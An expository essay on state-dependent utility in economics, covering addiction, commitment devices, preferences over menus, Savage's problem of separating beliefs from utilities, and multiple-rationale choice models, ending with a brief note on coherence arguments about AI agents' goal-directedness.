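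Kőszegi and Rabin think that economists could study addiction in this way, and they cite the finding that satiated addicts value a future dose of buprenorphine less than deprived addicts do. Both groups valued the same dose for the same future occasion, so if they were otherwise alike, at least one group misjudged its value. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that the satiated addicts underestimated their future craving. Because this mistake occurs in the cold state, it does not support Bernheim and Rangel's model, in which users forecast perfectly when cold and err only when hot. It also undermines the use of calm judgments as the standard for condemning hot ones.

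Many addicts describe their use as a mistake even while they are using, and the first of the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous is an admission of powerlessness over alcohol. These statements provide evidence that observing choices can't. But people who have joined a program that begins with such an admission are not a neutral sample, and someone who is ashamed of a choice has a motive to deny that it was one.

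Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that any data could show whether a person would have been happier choosing a different option from the same set. They think welfare economics doesn't need to know this, because it only needs to compare situations, such as a town with a casino and a town without one. On this view, a researcher could find that people are better off when a drug is unavailable without establishing that anyone who took it chose wrongly.

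## Planning for one's own changes of state

Someone deciding whether to move to a town with a casino is choosing which options she will have later. Economists call such a set of options a menu. A single choice made in a hot state rules out very little, because u(c, s) can give any value to whatever she chose. Her choices between menus are more informative, because they depend on what she expects to want in future states and on whether she approves of wanting it.

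### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who pick a menu now and a single item from it later. Under weak conditions, such a person ranks menus as if the value of a menu A were

V(A) = Σ_s max_{x ∈ A} u(x, s)

The decision maker finds the highest utility the menu offers in each future state, then adds up these utilities. The sum has no separate probabilities, so a more likely state has to have larger utilities.

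In the invented example, the shopper scores chips at 6.8 and an apple at 5.8 when hungry, and chips at 5 and an apple at 7 when fed. Today she is stocking her desk drawer for tomorrow afternoon, when she thinks she is equally likely to be hungry or fed.

| In the drawer | Best value if hungry | Best value if fed | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 6.8 | 5 | 11.8 |
| Apple | 5.8 | 7 | 12.8 |
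| Both | 6.8 | 7 | 13.8 |

If she can put only one snack in the drawer, she chooses the apple. But she would give up something to have the chips as well, because she might be hungry. If she were certain she wouldn't be hungry, the drawer with both snacks would be worth 7 to her, the same as the apple alone, and she would give up nothing to add the chips. Her willingness to give something up for a longer menu therefore shows that she is unsure of her future tastes.

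Kreps identified the conditions a person's ranking of menus must meet for the formula to fit, given a finite number of options. The ranking must be complete and transitive. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. And if adding nuts to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding them must still be worth nothing when that menu also has a chocolate bar on it. The formula satisfies this last condition because if nuts are never better than everything else on a menu, they still won't be when the menu gets longer.

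The condition about smaller menus gives the theory its sharpest prediction, that a person who fits Kreps's formula never pays to remove an option, though she may pay to add one. An extra item can raise the best value in a state but can't lower it, because she is free to ignore the item.

The formula does not determine which future tastes she expects to have. Suppose someone prefers longer menus of apples, chips and nuts to shorter ones and doesn't care which items are on them. Perhaps she expects to be in one of three moods, each of which makes a different snack worth 1 to her and the other two worth nothing. Menus of one, two and three snacks are then worth 1, 2 and 3. Or perhaps each mood gives her a full ranking, with her first choice worth 2, her second 1 and her third 0. The three rankings are apple over nuts over chips, chips over apple over nuts, and nuts over chips over apple. The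 menus are then worth 3, 5 and 6. Both accounts fit all her choices between menus, yet they share no future tastes.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) removed this ambiguity in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu holds an apple and a ticket that gives chips or nuts on a coin flip, and an experimenter offers to add a second ticket, for an apple or chips. On the first account, the second ticket is useless because in every mood the apple or the first ticket is at least as good. On the second account, it is the best item whenever she ranks chips over apple over nuts, and it raises the value of the menu from 4.5 to 5. Whether she would pay for the second ticket shows which account is wrong.

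Dekel and colleagues proved that a person's ranking of menus determines an essentially unique set of possible future tastes, if each of those tastes obeys expected utility. They assumed only that the ranking is continuous, that she isn't indifferent between all menus, and that she sees no value or harm in being able to flip a coin between items already on the menu.

### When a shorter menu is better

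People do sometimes try to get rid of options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but expects to crave a hamburger at noon. She might choose a restaurant that serves no meat, which Kreps's agent would never strictly prefer. In their model, a menu is worth

U(A) = max_{x ∈ A} [u(x) + v(x)] − max_{y ∈ A} v(y)

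Here u ranks meals by how good they would be if she had no alternative, and v ranks them by how tempting they are. If she resists the most tempting item, her utility falls by the difference in v between that item and the one she chooses. If she gives in, she avoids this loss but may end up with a worse meal.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. To a diner, a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal is worth 10, and a stand that serves only the hamburger is worth 4. At a restaurant that serves both, she compares 10 + 0 with 4 + 3, orders the vegetarian meal, and loses 3 to the strain of resisting the hamburger, so the restaurant is worth 7. If the hamburger is more tempting, with v = 8, she compares 10 with 12 and orders it. The restaurant that serves both is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger stand.

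Gul and Pesendorfer replace Kreps's condition with Set Betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two combined must be no better than A and no worse than B. This lets a longer menu be worse, but only within limits. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that these limits exclude plausible kinds of temptation. A dieter might not know whether she will crave something sweet or salty. If each craving has a 50 percent chance and resisting it lowers her utility by 4, then adding cake to a menu of fruit lowers her utility by 2 on average, and so does adding crisps. Adding both lowers it by 4, which makes that menu worse than either the one with cake or the one with crisps.

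The person in this model has a single ranking of meals together with the menus they came from, and it stays the same from morning to noon. At both times, she prefers a vegetarian meal from a menu without a hamburger. An older approach treats commitment as a conflict between a person's earlier and later preferences. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, traces it to a 1956 article by the economist Robert Strotz, who noticed ordinary ways people bind themselves, such as having a nine-month academic salary spread over twelve months or joining Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest.

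Someone who always gives in to temptation behaves identically under both approaches, but the approaches differ in what they imply about her welfare. If her morning and noon selves have different preferences, taking the hamburger away helps the morning self and harms the noon self. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, it makes her better off.

### Clinics that refuse

Bernheim and Rangel used choices between menus to argue that a standard maximizer, even one whose tastes depend on her state, cannot be an addict. She might enter a rehabilitation clinic to avoid the cues that make her crave a drug, but they point out that she should prefer a clinic that supplied the drug on request, in case a craving came anyway.

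For example, the drinker in Laibson's cue model gets a utility of 8 from abstaining and 5 from drinking when there is no cue. When there is a cue, she gets 1.75 from abstaining and 3.75 from drinking. Suppose she meets a cue on half of her evenings at home, but on only one evening in ten at a clinic.

| Plan | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Home | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3.75 = 5.875 |
| Clinic that refuses alcohol | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1.75 = 7.375 |
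| Clinic that serves it on request | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3.75 = 7.575 |

She goes to a clinic, but she would pay extra for one with a bar. This holds even if drinking does long-term harm, because during a craving she would weigh that harm and order a drink only if it was still worthwhile.

Disulfiram is harder still to explain. It interferes with the liver's processing of alcohol, so anyone who drinks after taking it becomes violently ill. It doesn't remove any cue. For the drinker at home, it makes drinking worse than abstaining even during a craving, and it lowers her expected utility from 5.875 to 4.875. She should therefore refuse the pill even if it is free, yet alcoholics take it voluntarily.

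A utility theorist's most promising reply is that a clinic changes the patient's state by refusing her the drug. Ainslie's evidence suggests that smokers and opiate users crave much less when they know they can't have the drug soon. If a bar in the clinic brought the drinker's cravings back to one evening in two, that clinic would be worth only 5.875 to her, and she would choose the one that refuses to serve her. Kreps's formula cannot represent this, because it makes the chance of each state independent of the menu. Bernheim and Rangel object that many addicts enter rehabilitation expecting cravings and wanting to control how they react. They raise the same objection to temptation models, which they think can explain commitment only if removing the drug suppresses the craving for it. But a patient might expect cravings in either clinic and still expect fewer or weaker ones where the drug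 is unavailable.

She may also have reasons unrelated to her future choices. A clinic that gave out drugs would fill up with intoxicated patients, who are themselves cues for craving, and a spouse or a judge might not be impressed by a stay there. These reasons would not apply to someone taking disulfiram in private.

The theorist could also drop Kreps's condition and let some future tastes count against a menu, as Gul and Pesendorfer do. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) combine this approach with Kreps's uncertainty about tastes in a model of saving. The person in the model wants to stop herself from overspending but also wants money available in case she has a good reason to spend it, so she may want to remove some options and keep others.

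This freedom weakens the theory's predictions. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) relaxed both of Kreps's substantive conditions and still obtained a sum over states. If the number of options is finite and states can count negatively, some sum of this kind fits any complete and transitive ranking of menus, including that of a person who likes menus with an odd number of items and dislikes those with an even number. A utility theorist who explains the strict clinic this way therefore needs an extra restriction, such as Set Betweenness, to rule out any of these rankings.

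Bernheim and Rangel's model easily explains why a user would choose the strict clinic. She will take the drug whenever she enters the hot mode, so she has good reason to go where there isn't any. The model explains disulfiram less well. Consequences do not affect what a drinker does in the hot mode, so she would drink even after taking the pill and become ill. But Bernheim and Rangel report that disulfiram makes relapse less frequent. Either knowing that a drink will make her sick sometimes keeps her from entering the hot mode, or people who crave alcohol still weigh consequences.

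The pill fits better with the uneven discounting described earlier, in which people put an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. A person who knows she discounts this way expects to drink when the moment comes and disapproves in advance. Illness that starts within minutes is soon enough to deter her later self, unlike liver disease in twenty years. Bernheim and Rangel concede that, of the rival theories, this one best explains commitment.

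### Evidence on commitment

In experiments, some people choose to restrict their own future options. Casari, in *Pre-commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment*, let people choose between binding themselves and staying flexible, to find out why choices change as a date approaches. People who are only uncertain about the future should want flexibility, but people who expect their preferences to shift against their own plans should want to be bound. Many participants chose to commit. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, let customers of two home grocery delivery programs order food in advance and then change the order on delivery. Many changed it, and when the researchers offered to make the advance order final, about half accepted.

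Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who fit Gul and Pesendorfer's model rather than the discounting model. People who fit either model might want to remove a temptation, but only those who fit Gul and Pesendorfer's would do so while expecting to resist it, to spare themselves the effort. Her subjects did a tedious task during which they might be able to read a story. She asked them whether they wanted the story to be available, then randomly made it available to some who had wanted it removed. Between a quarter and a third of subjects wanted the story removed even though they expected to resist it.

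People may accept commitments for poor reasons, which weakens this evidence. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of a gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they made enough visits in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never pay more, so nobody who trusted their future self would choose it. But 64 percent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12 and 32 percent when it was 16. The contracts also raised attendance, by about 3.5 visits on average among members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition.

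Carrera and colleagues then offered people the reverse choice, between $80 outright and $80 only if they made fewer visits than the target. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted these contracts, and about half of those who had committed to going more also committed to going less. A self-control problem is unlikely to explain wanting both. The researchers conclude that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth, and that those most prone to misjudging accept contracts of either kind. Only 17 of the 33 studies of commitment contracts they reviewed mentioned possible confounds.

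They also told some members their own past visit counts, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits. This reduced demand for contracts to go more. On the usual reading of commitment, people who become more aware of a self-control problem should want more help with it. But a member who learns how rarely she goes also learns that she may well miss the target and lose $80, so the result doesn't show that the people who wanted contracts before were unaware of their problem.

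The gym study contains a better measure of whether people want to change their own behavior. If a member expects to visit 8 times, an extra dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would give up $10 to get it, the additional $2 is what she will pay to get herself to go more often. By this method, members valued each additional visit they could get themselves to make at $1.78 on average. Many members therefore did expect to go less than they wanted to, even though their choice of contract was a poor guide to which members these were.

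If self-control problems are common, it is puzzling that so few businesses sell commitment. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) proposes that people value flexibility. In its model, a person must do a one-hour task, loses $5 for every day she delays, and doesn't know in advance how costly the hour will be on any given day. She discounts everything later by a factor of 0.7, and she knows it. If the cost of the hour varies between $0 and $40, she still prefers not to set a deadline, because it might fall on a very busy day. Someone less uncertain might want a deadline, but a $5 fee is enough to deter most such people. The rarity of commitment is therefore only weak evidence that people approve of their later choices.

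Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) adds that people may get commitment without explicitly asking for it. People voluntarily join schools and employers that set deadlines and supervise work, though these institutions rarely advertise those features. Demand for commitment could therefore be larger than the market for it suggests. But people mostly take jobs for the pay, so their willingness to accept a boss is weak evidence that they wanted one.

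Broken plans are also weaker evidence of changing preferences than they appear. Suppose a worker will prefer chips to fruit by 1 on 70 percent of afternoons, and fruit to chips by 5 on the other 30 percent. When she chooses a week ahead, fruit is better on average by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, so she orders fruit. On the day, she switches to chips 70 percent of the time, as a person with one stable u(c, s) should. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove a general version of this result. When people may learn something between the two choices, and each person has a most preferred option and likes others less the further they are from it, the data reject stable preferences only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Such complete reversals are rare, and even the large shift toward unhealthy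 snacks in Read and van Leeuwen's study is not one. Strack and Taubinsky show that putting prices on the options can establish whether preferences changed, as the gym study's dollar values do.

People do not always depart from their plans. *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) analyzed 3,666 choices in a university canteen and found no inconsistency over time in how healthy people's meals were as a whole. People offset a less healthy dish of one type with a healthier dish of another.

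### Foresight and exploitation

People with the same swings in appetite can plan for them differently. One person foresees her evening hunger and thinks food really will be worth more to her then, so she packs a sandwich and keeps the cupboard full, as Kreps's agent would. A second person also foresees the hunger but expects it to make her eat badly, so she keeps no chips in the house. A third does not foresee her hunger and does neither. If each of them found a bag of chips at nine in the evening, all three might eat it, and an observer could tell them apart only by what they had done that morning.

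A trader can exploit an agent whose tastes change if the agent mispredicts those changes. Suppose a snack is worth $5 to an agent when it is hungry and $1 when it is full, and that the agent has projection bias of strength α = 0.4. While the agent is hungry, a trader offers to sell it a snack for delivery after its next meal. The agent predicts that the snack will then be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = $2.60, so it will pay up to that much. If it pays the full $2.60 and resells the snack for $1 once it is full, it loses $1.60. The trader can repeat the deal every time the agent gets hungry.

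The trader can also profit by buying from the agent while it is full. If the agent owns a snack that will arrive when it is next hungry, it predicts that the snack will be worth 0.6 × $5 + 0.4 × $1 = $3.40 and will sell it for that. Once hungry, it will pay up to $5 to buy the snack back, losing up to another $1.60.

With α = 0, the agent loses nothing on either deal. It pays at most $1 for a snack that will arrive when it is full and asks at least $5 for one that will arrive when it is hungry. It will also pay $5 for an immediate snack when hungry and sell one for $1 when full, but it isn't being exploited, because it eats the snack it buys and gets $5 of value from it. The agent treats a snack when hungry and a snack when full as two different goods with stable prices. The mistaken forecast causes the losses, which are largest at α = 1, when the agent plans entirely by its present tastes,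 pays $5 for a delayed snack that is worth $1 to it on arrival, and loses $4.

Someone who foresees her hunger and resists it can be exploited in a different way. If a dieter pays a neighbor $1 each morning to take away her chips and $1 each evening to give them back, she ends the day with the same chips and $2 less. But if she fully foresees her evening hunger, she will expect to buy the chips back, and she won't pay in the morning unless the neighbor agrees to refuse her in the evening. Ulysses made this kind of arrangement before sailing past the Sirens by telling his crew to tie him more tightly if he begged them to let him go.

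Partial foresight can leave people worse off than no foresight. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the gym's members discounted everything later by an extra factor of 0.55 but expected their future selves to use 0.84. People like this foresee enough of the problem to buy a commitment but underestimate how strong it must be. The researchers also estimate that accepting the 12-visit contract left members worse off by $18.69 each on average. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people a savings account for which they chose their own installments and the penalty for missing them. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had picked penalties too small to keep them to the plan. Someone with no foresight would not have signed up and so would have avoided the loss. Likewise, Sadoff and colleagues found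 that the grocery customers who changed their orders most were less likely to accept the commitment.

In principle, a researcher can test how well a person predicts her own choices by comparing the menus she picks with what she later chooses from them. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, work out when the future tastes implied by her choice of menus match those implied by her later choices, meaning that she anticipates them correctly. In practice, most experiments have asked people for a single prediction of what they will do, and Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, note that these predictions do not seem to predict who wants commitment. They suggest that a single prediction may leave out too much information. A person who predicts the most likely outcome, but gives it only a 40 percent chance and expects to do less work otherwise,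 is not obviously naive when she does less. They therefore ask people for the probability of each amount of work they might choose a week later, and let them pay a penny for each option they want to add to or remove from that later menu.

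## What choices reveal about a state-dependent utility function

Coutts and Toussaert measured people's expectations by asking them for probabilities. Economists more often try to infer both beliefs and values from choices, which is hard when utility depends on a state. If a person doesn't know which state will occur, her choices reveal only the product of each state's probability and the utility she would get in it. If nobody observes the state she is in when she chooses, a theorist can explain almost any choice by assuming she was in a suitable state.

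### Bets on tomorrow's hunger

Suppose an experimenter offers a woman tickets for snacks tomorrow afternoon. Each ticket gives her x snacks if she is hungry by then and y snacks if she isn't. She thinks hunger has a probability of 0.5, and a snack is worth 2 to her if she is hungry and 1 if she is not. The expected utility of a ticket is

0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × 1y = x + 0.5y

A second woman thinks hunger has a probability of 0.8, and a snack is worth 1.25 to her if she is hungry and 2.5 if she is not. For her, a ticket is worth

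0.8 × 1.25x + 0.2 × 2.5y = x + 0.5y

The two women rank all possible tickets identically. Yet hunger doubles the value of a snack for the first woman and halves it for the second, so their choices of tickets don't even reveal whether hunger raises or lowers the value of a snack to them.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a general recipe for constructing such pairs, which is to multiply each state's probability by any positive number, divide the utility in that state by the same number, and rescale the new probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the numbers are 1.6 for hunger and 0.4 for its absence.

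A theorist who only wants to predict which tickets the women will choose can ignore the difference and work with the products. The difference matters once the probabilities change. If a doctor convinced both women that their chance of being hungry was exactly one half, the first would still value a snack when hungry twice as much as one when fed. The second would value tickets at 0.625x + 1.25y, so she would prefer a snack when fed to one when hungry.

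Whether a choice reflects preferences or beliefs also matters to anyone trying to change behavior. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen considers a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. More comfortable belts would help if people dislike wearing them, and an information campaign would help if people think that only reckless drivers crash. Either could explain why a driver doesn't wear a belt.

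### Savage's assumptions and Aumann's objection

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published the standard method for deriving probabilities from bets. Two of his postulates, the third and fourth, restrict how a state may affect preferences. Under the third, someone who prefers one prize to another outright must also prefer to receive it in each event that matters to her choices. Under the fourth, someone who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another must make the same choice whatever the prize is. Her choice of event then seems to show which one she thinks is more likely.

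In a 1971 letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann raised an awkward case. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and what a prize is worth to him depends on whether she lives. Baccelli works out what Mr. Smith's bets would reveal under four possible reactions to her death. In all four, $x is worth x to him if she lives.

Her death might make him more cautious, so that $x would be worth √x to him instead of x. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance, and he can choose which of two events wins him a prize. The first is that the operation fails, and the second is that it succeeds and a spinner with five equal sectors, one of them red, stops on red. The second event has a probability of 0.1. With a prize of $100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he appears to think success with red is more likely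 than failure. With a prize of $9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he appears to think failure is more likely. This violates the fourth postulate, because the size of the prize changes which event he prefers to bet on.

Or his wife's death might make him an ascetic who regards money as a burden, so that $x is worth −x to him. He would then rather stake a prize on an impossible event than on her death. Such preferences violate the third postulate, though Baccelli shows that they can satisfy the fourth.

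In the other two cases, Mr. Smith satisfies all of Savage's postulates, but the method gets his beliefs wrong. If his wife's death would leave him downhearted and able to enjoy everything only half as much, he would bet exactly like someone who valued money equally in both states and thought she had a two-thirds chance of living. Savage's method would assign him that belief, although he thinks her chance is one half. If her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would see no point in winning a bet on it, and the method would give her death a probability of zero.

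Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if one also assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discussed this problem in 1990. A change of currency shows how arbitrary the assumption can be. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 yen in another, and a bettor is indifferent between receiving $1 in the first state and $1 in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, she thinks them equally likely. If a yen is worth the same to her in both, her probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. Her bets can satisfy the postulates in either currency, and we can't tell from them which currency has a constant value for her.

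Savage answered Aumann by redescribing the prizes. Mr. Smith wins either "$50 and she has lived" or "$50 and she has died", and these are different outcomes. The earlier sections likewise treated chips when hungry and chips after dinner as different things to want. Baccelli objects to the redescription here because Savage's theory needs preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, so Mr. Smith would have to evaluate a bet that pays "$50 and she has lived" in the event that she dies. Baccelli also objects that the redescription excludes state-dependent utility by definition, when it should be something that a person's preferences might or might not show.

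### Separating probability from utility

The economist Drèze began working on this problem in his 1958 doctoral thesis. His solution uses actions that change how likely the states are. In the snack example, an experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether a woman eats lunch or skips it. Before the toss, she chooses a side of the coin. If it lands on that side, she also gets a bonus of one snack if she is hungry in the afternoon and two if she isn't.

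For a woman with the first set of utilities, the bonus is worth 2 in either state, so she doesn't care which side it goes with. With the second set, it is worth 1.25 if she is hungry and 5 if she is not, so she wants it on the side that gives her lunch. Her choice distinguishes the two accounts even if the experimenter doesn't know how much lunch reduces her chance of being hungry.

The test works only if skipping lunch doesn't change the value of a snack except through hunger, and if there is enough variation to change the probability of every state. Drèze gives the example of a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores, who might meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or one that breaks the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew changes the odds between the two kinds of damage but not the odds of a storm. Tomorrow's weather forecast will change the odds of a storm. Only the sailor's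 choices about both together can separate all his probabilities from his utilities. Drèze concedes that the full conditions probably fail in most situations. He also takes the probability of each forecast as given, so the theorist has to assume part of the sailor's beliefs.

For cases like Mr. Smith's, where the person can't affect the outcome, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, used preferences under hypothetical probabilities and required them to be consistent with the person's actual preferences. In a related theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, which Baccelli explains in detail, Mr. Smith compares lotteries over pairs such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with stated odds. His own beliefs about the operation don't affect these comparisons, so they reveal his utilities. His real bets reveal products of probability and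 utility, and dividing these by the utilities gives his probabilities, up to a common scale. For the first woman, products of 1 and 0.5 divided by utilities of 2 and 1 give 0.5 and 0.5.

This method recovers the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It can't recover the probability that the devastated husband assigns to his wife's death, but it shows that he refuses to bet on it because money would mean nothing to him if she died. His refusal therefore doesn't imply that he thinks her death is impossible.

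Nobody can offer Mr. Smith a choice between $100 with his wife alive and nothing with his wife dead, so he can only report which he prefers. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs such preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the person has no influence over the states. This seems right for the downhearted husband, whose bets fit two different beliefs equally well. The argument is less conclusive for the cautious and ascetic husbands, because it rests on Baccelli knowing of no method that would work from bets alone. The hardest case in the paper has four events, in which $x is worth x, −x, √x and −√x respectively.

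The identification problem is less serious for hunger than for events such as an election or the survival of Mr. Smith's wife, because an experimenter can produce hunger. A person can actually choose between being hungry with two snacks and being fed with one. If a lottery with known odds decides who gets lunch, and lunch reliably determines who is hungry, the experimenter can offer Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical lotteries as real choices.

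Mononen proved in 2025 that the problem can also disappear when people depart from expected utility. Suppose the first woman has no single probability for hunger, but thinks it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each ticket by the lowest expected utility it could have. Baccelli's recipe then fails. If we multiply the probabilities (0.4, 0.6) by 1.6 and 0.4, the results add up to 0.88, but if we do the same to (0.6, 0.4), they add up to 1.12. Each pair needs a different divisor to become probabilities again, and this changes how the woman ranks tickets.

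Mononen's simplest example is a buyer of health insurance who has no idea how likely an injury is and judges every contract by its worst outcome. This buyer wants enough cover to make utility the same with and without the injury, so the purchase reveals two amounts of money, one in each state, that give equal utility. The general theorem shows that, in a wide class of such models, a person's choices determine both the range of her probabilities and how strongly she cares about outcomes in each state, provided she is uncertain about the relative likelihood of all the states that affect her choices. Under expected utility, choices do not determine both, which Mononen calls a "knife-edge case".

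This conflicts with Baccelli's view that the problem has nothing to do with whether people follow expected utility. But the theorem helps only with people who are uncertain in the required way. A woman who has eaten lunch at noon for twenty years may have a definite idea of how likely she is to be hungry at four, in which case the theorem doesn't help.

### Internal states that nobody observes

A theorist often sees only what people choose and has to guess what state they were in, whereas the experimenter who sells tickets eventually finds out whether the buyer is hungry. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) worked out how much a theorist can explain with such guesses.

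A choice function picks one option from every menu that can be made from N options. A set of orderings explains a choice function if each chosen option is the best on its menu according to at least one of the orderings. Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 orderings are enough to explain any choice function, and that the proportion of choice functions that fewer orderings can explain tends to zero as N grows.

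One of their examples, from a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, has three dishes. A diner chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ordering fits, because it would have to put chicken above steak for the first menu and steak above chicken for the second. Two orderings are enough:

- steak, then chicken, then frog's legs
- frog's legs, then chicken, then steak

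The first ordering explains why the diner takes steak from the full menu, and the second explains why he takes chicken over steak. Any choice he makes between frog's legs and one other dish also fits one of these orderings.

The general proof uses the same trick. Let b be any option that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each other option gets an ordering that ranks it first and b second. When the person chooses an option other than b, the ordering that ranks that option first explains the choice. When she chooses b, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and the ordering that ranks the missing option first puts b above everything else on the menu.

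With three dishes, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible choice functions, because a diner chooses one dish from the full menu and one from each of the three pairs. A single preference ordering can explain 6 of these functions, and at most two orderings are needed to explain any of the 24. Explaining the diner's choices by two moods therefore predicts nothing if the theorist can decide after each meal which mood the diner was in.

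It helps to say in advance when each ordering applies. If the diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, he should use one ordering when they are on the menu and another when they aren't. Only 10 of the 24 choice functions fit that account.

How much a theory rules out also depends on the number of options. The bound in Kalai and colleagues' proof implies that with 20 options, 18 or fewer orderings can explain less than 0.2 percent of choice functions. So a theory with two hidden moods can explain any choice function over three dishes but almost none over 20. In practice, researchers observe far less than a complete choice function. Read and van Leeuwen offered their office workers a single range of six snacks, and any choice from it can be explained by an ordering that puts the chosen snack first.

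The number of orderings needed to explain someone's choices is only a rough guide to whether the explanation is good. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, to avoid looking greedy, is easy to understand. But a theorist who ignores manners and uses only orderings of the slices needs 3 orderings to explain this behavior for 8 slices and 10 for 1,024.

A verbal description can also suggest the wrong number of motives. Suppose a shopper buys the tastiest snack if it scores above 5 for taste, and otherwise buys the cheapest. This sounds like two motives, but a single ordering produces it, with snacks that score above 5 ranked first, by taste, and the rest ranked below them, by price. Now suppose she buys the tastiest snack unless it costs more than $5, in which case she buys the cheapest. Offered a $4 pie and less tasty $1 chips, she takes the pie. If the store adds a delicious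 $8 cake, she switches to the chips. No single ordering can produce both choices, because it would have to rank the pie and the chips each above the other. A drive model that switches between two drives may or may not be equivalent to one stable preference, depending on what triggers the switch.

Models in which several selves make each decision together have a similar problem. If the selves added up fixed utilities, the total would be another fixed utility function, and their choices would look like one person's. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied rules for combining preferences that can depend on the menu. They found that even when the exact rule is known, there are typically no testable predictions unless the number of selves is limited. The working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), adds that under one further assumption,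 five selves are generally enough to account for each "mistake" in the person's choices. Explaining each new anomaly by adding a self is therefore little evidence for a model.

### The case for stable tastes

Economists had worried about this kind of freedom long before these theorems. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) wrote that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom". They argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and look the same to everyone. On their view, an economist who explains a change in behavior by a change in taste has stopped looking for a cause. Assuming that tastes are stable forces the economist to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, which are subject to known constraints, such as the rule that people buy less of something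 when its price rises.

They applied this to addiction by treating people as producers. In their model, a person uses heroin to produce euphoria, and using it reduces her capacity to get euphoria from it later. Suppose a dose at first yields 5 units of euphoria and she takes two doses to get 10. Later a dose yields only 2.5. Each unit of euphoria now takes twice as much heroin, so she chooses less of it, but if she cuts back only to 8 units, she needs 3.2 doses. Her heroin use has risen, although her taste for euphoria hasn't changed. Music works the other way, because listening to it builds a skill that makes later listening more rewarding.

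Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly. They defend it by its results, claiming that the assumption that tastes differ has illuminated no significant behavior. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment published under the same title as their paper, tested whether preferences are stable by randomly changing people's opportunities. It measured risk attitudes, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between people at a given time. These differences count against the claim that people's tastes are similar, but each person's tastes could still be stable.

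A deeper problem is that the objection to explaining choices by unobserved tastes also applies to explaining them by unobserved productivity. A researcher can't observe someone's capacity to get euphoria from heroin any more than their taste for it. Hunger could be modeled the same way, by assuming that people want satisfaction, produce it from food, and get more of it from the same food when their stomachs are empty. This model would predict exactly the same purchases as u(c, s). A rule for how the hidden quantity changes would restrict the theory. Becker and Murphy, for example, use a stock of past use, which a researcher can calculate from what someone has smoked.

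The assumption of stable tastes doesn't supply such a rule or settle what it implies. In the 1977 model, a tax on a harmfully addictive good has a relatively small effect on how much addicts use. Becker and Murphy's 1988 model also assumes stable tastes, but it allows the response to a tax to grow over time.

### Utility over whole histories

The same problem appears in an argument about artificial agents. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent", meaning roughly that a capable agent will look like an expected-utility maximizer, since one that did not would harm its own interests. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that every agent looks like one. Whatever an agent does, it maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history containing its actions and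 0 to every other history. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's point with a creature that only twitches on the ground, whose utility function can reward whatever twitches it makes.

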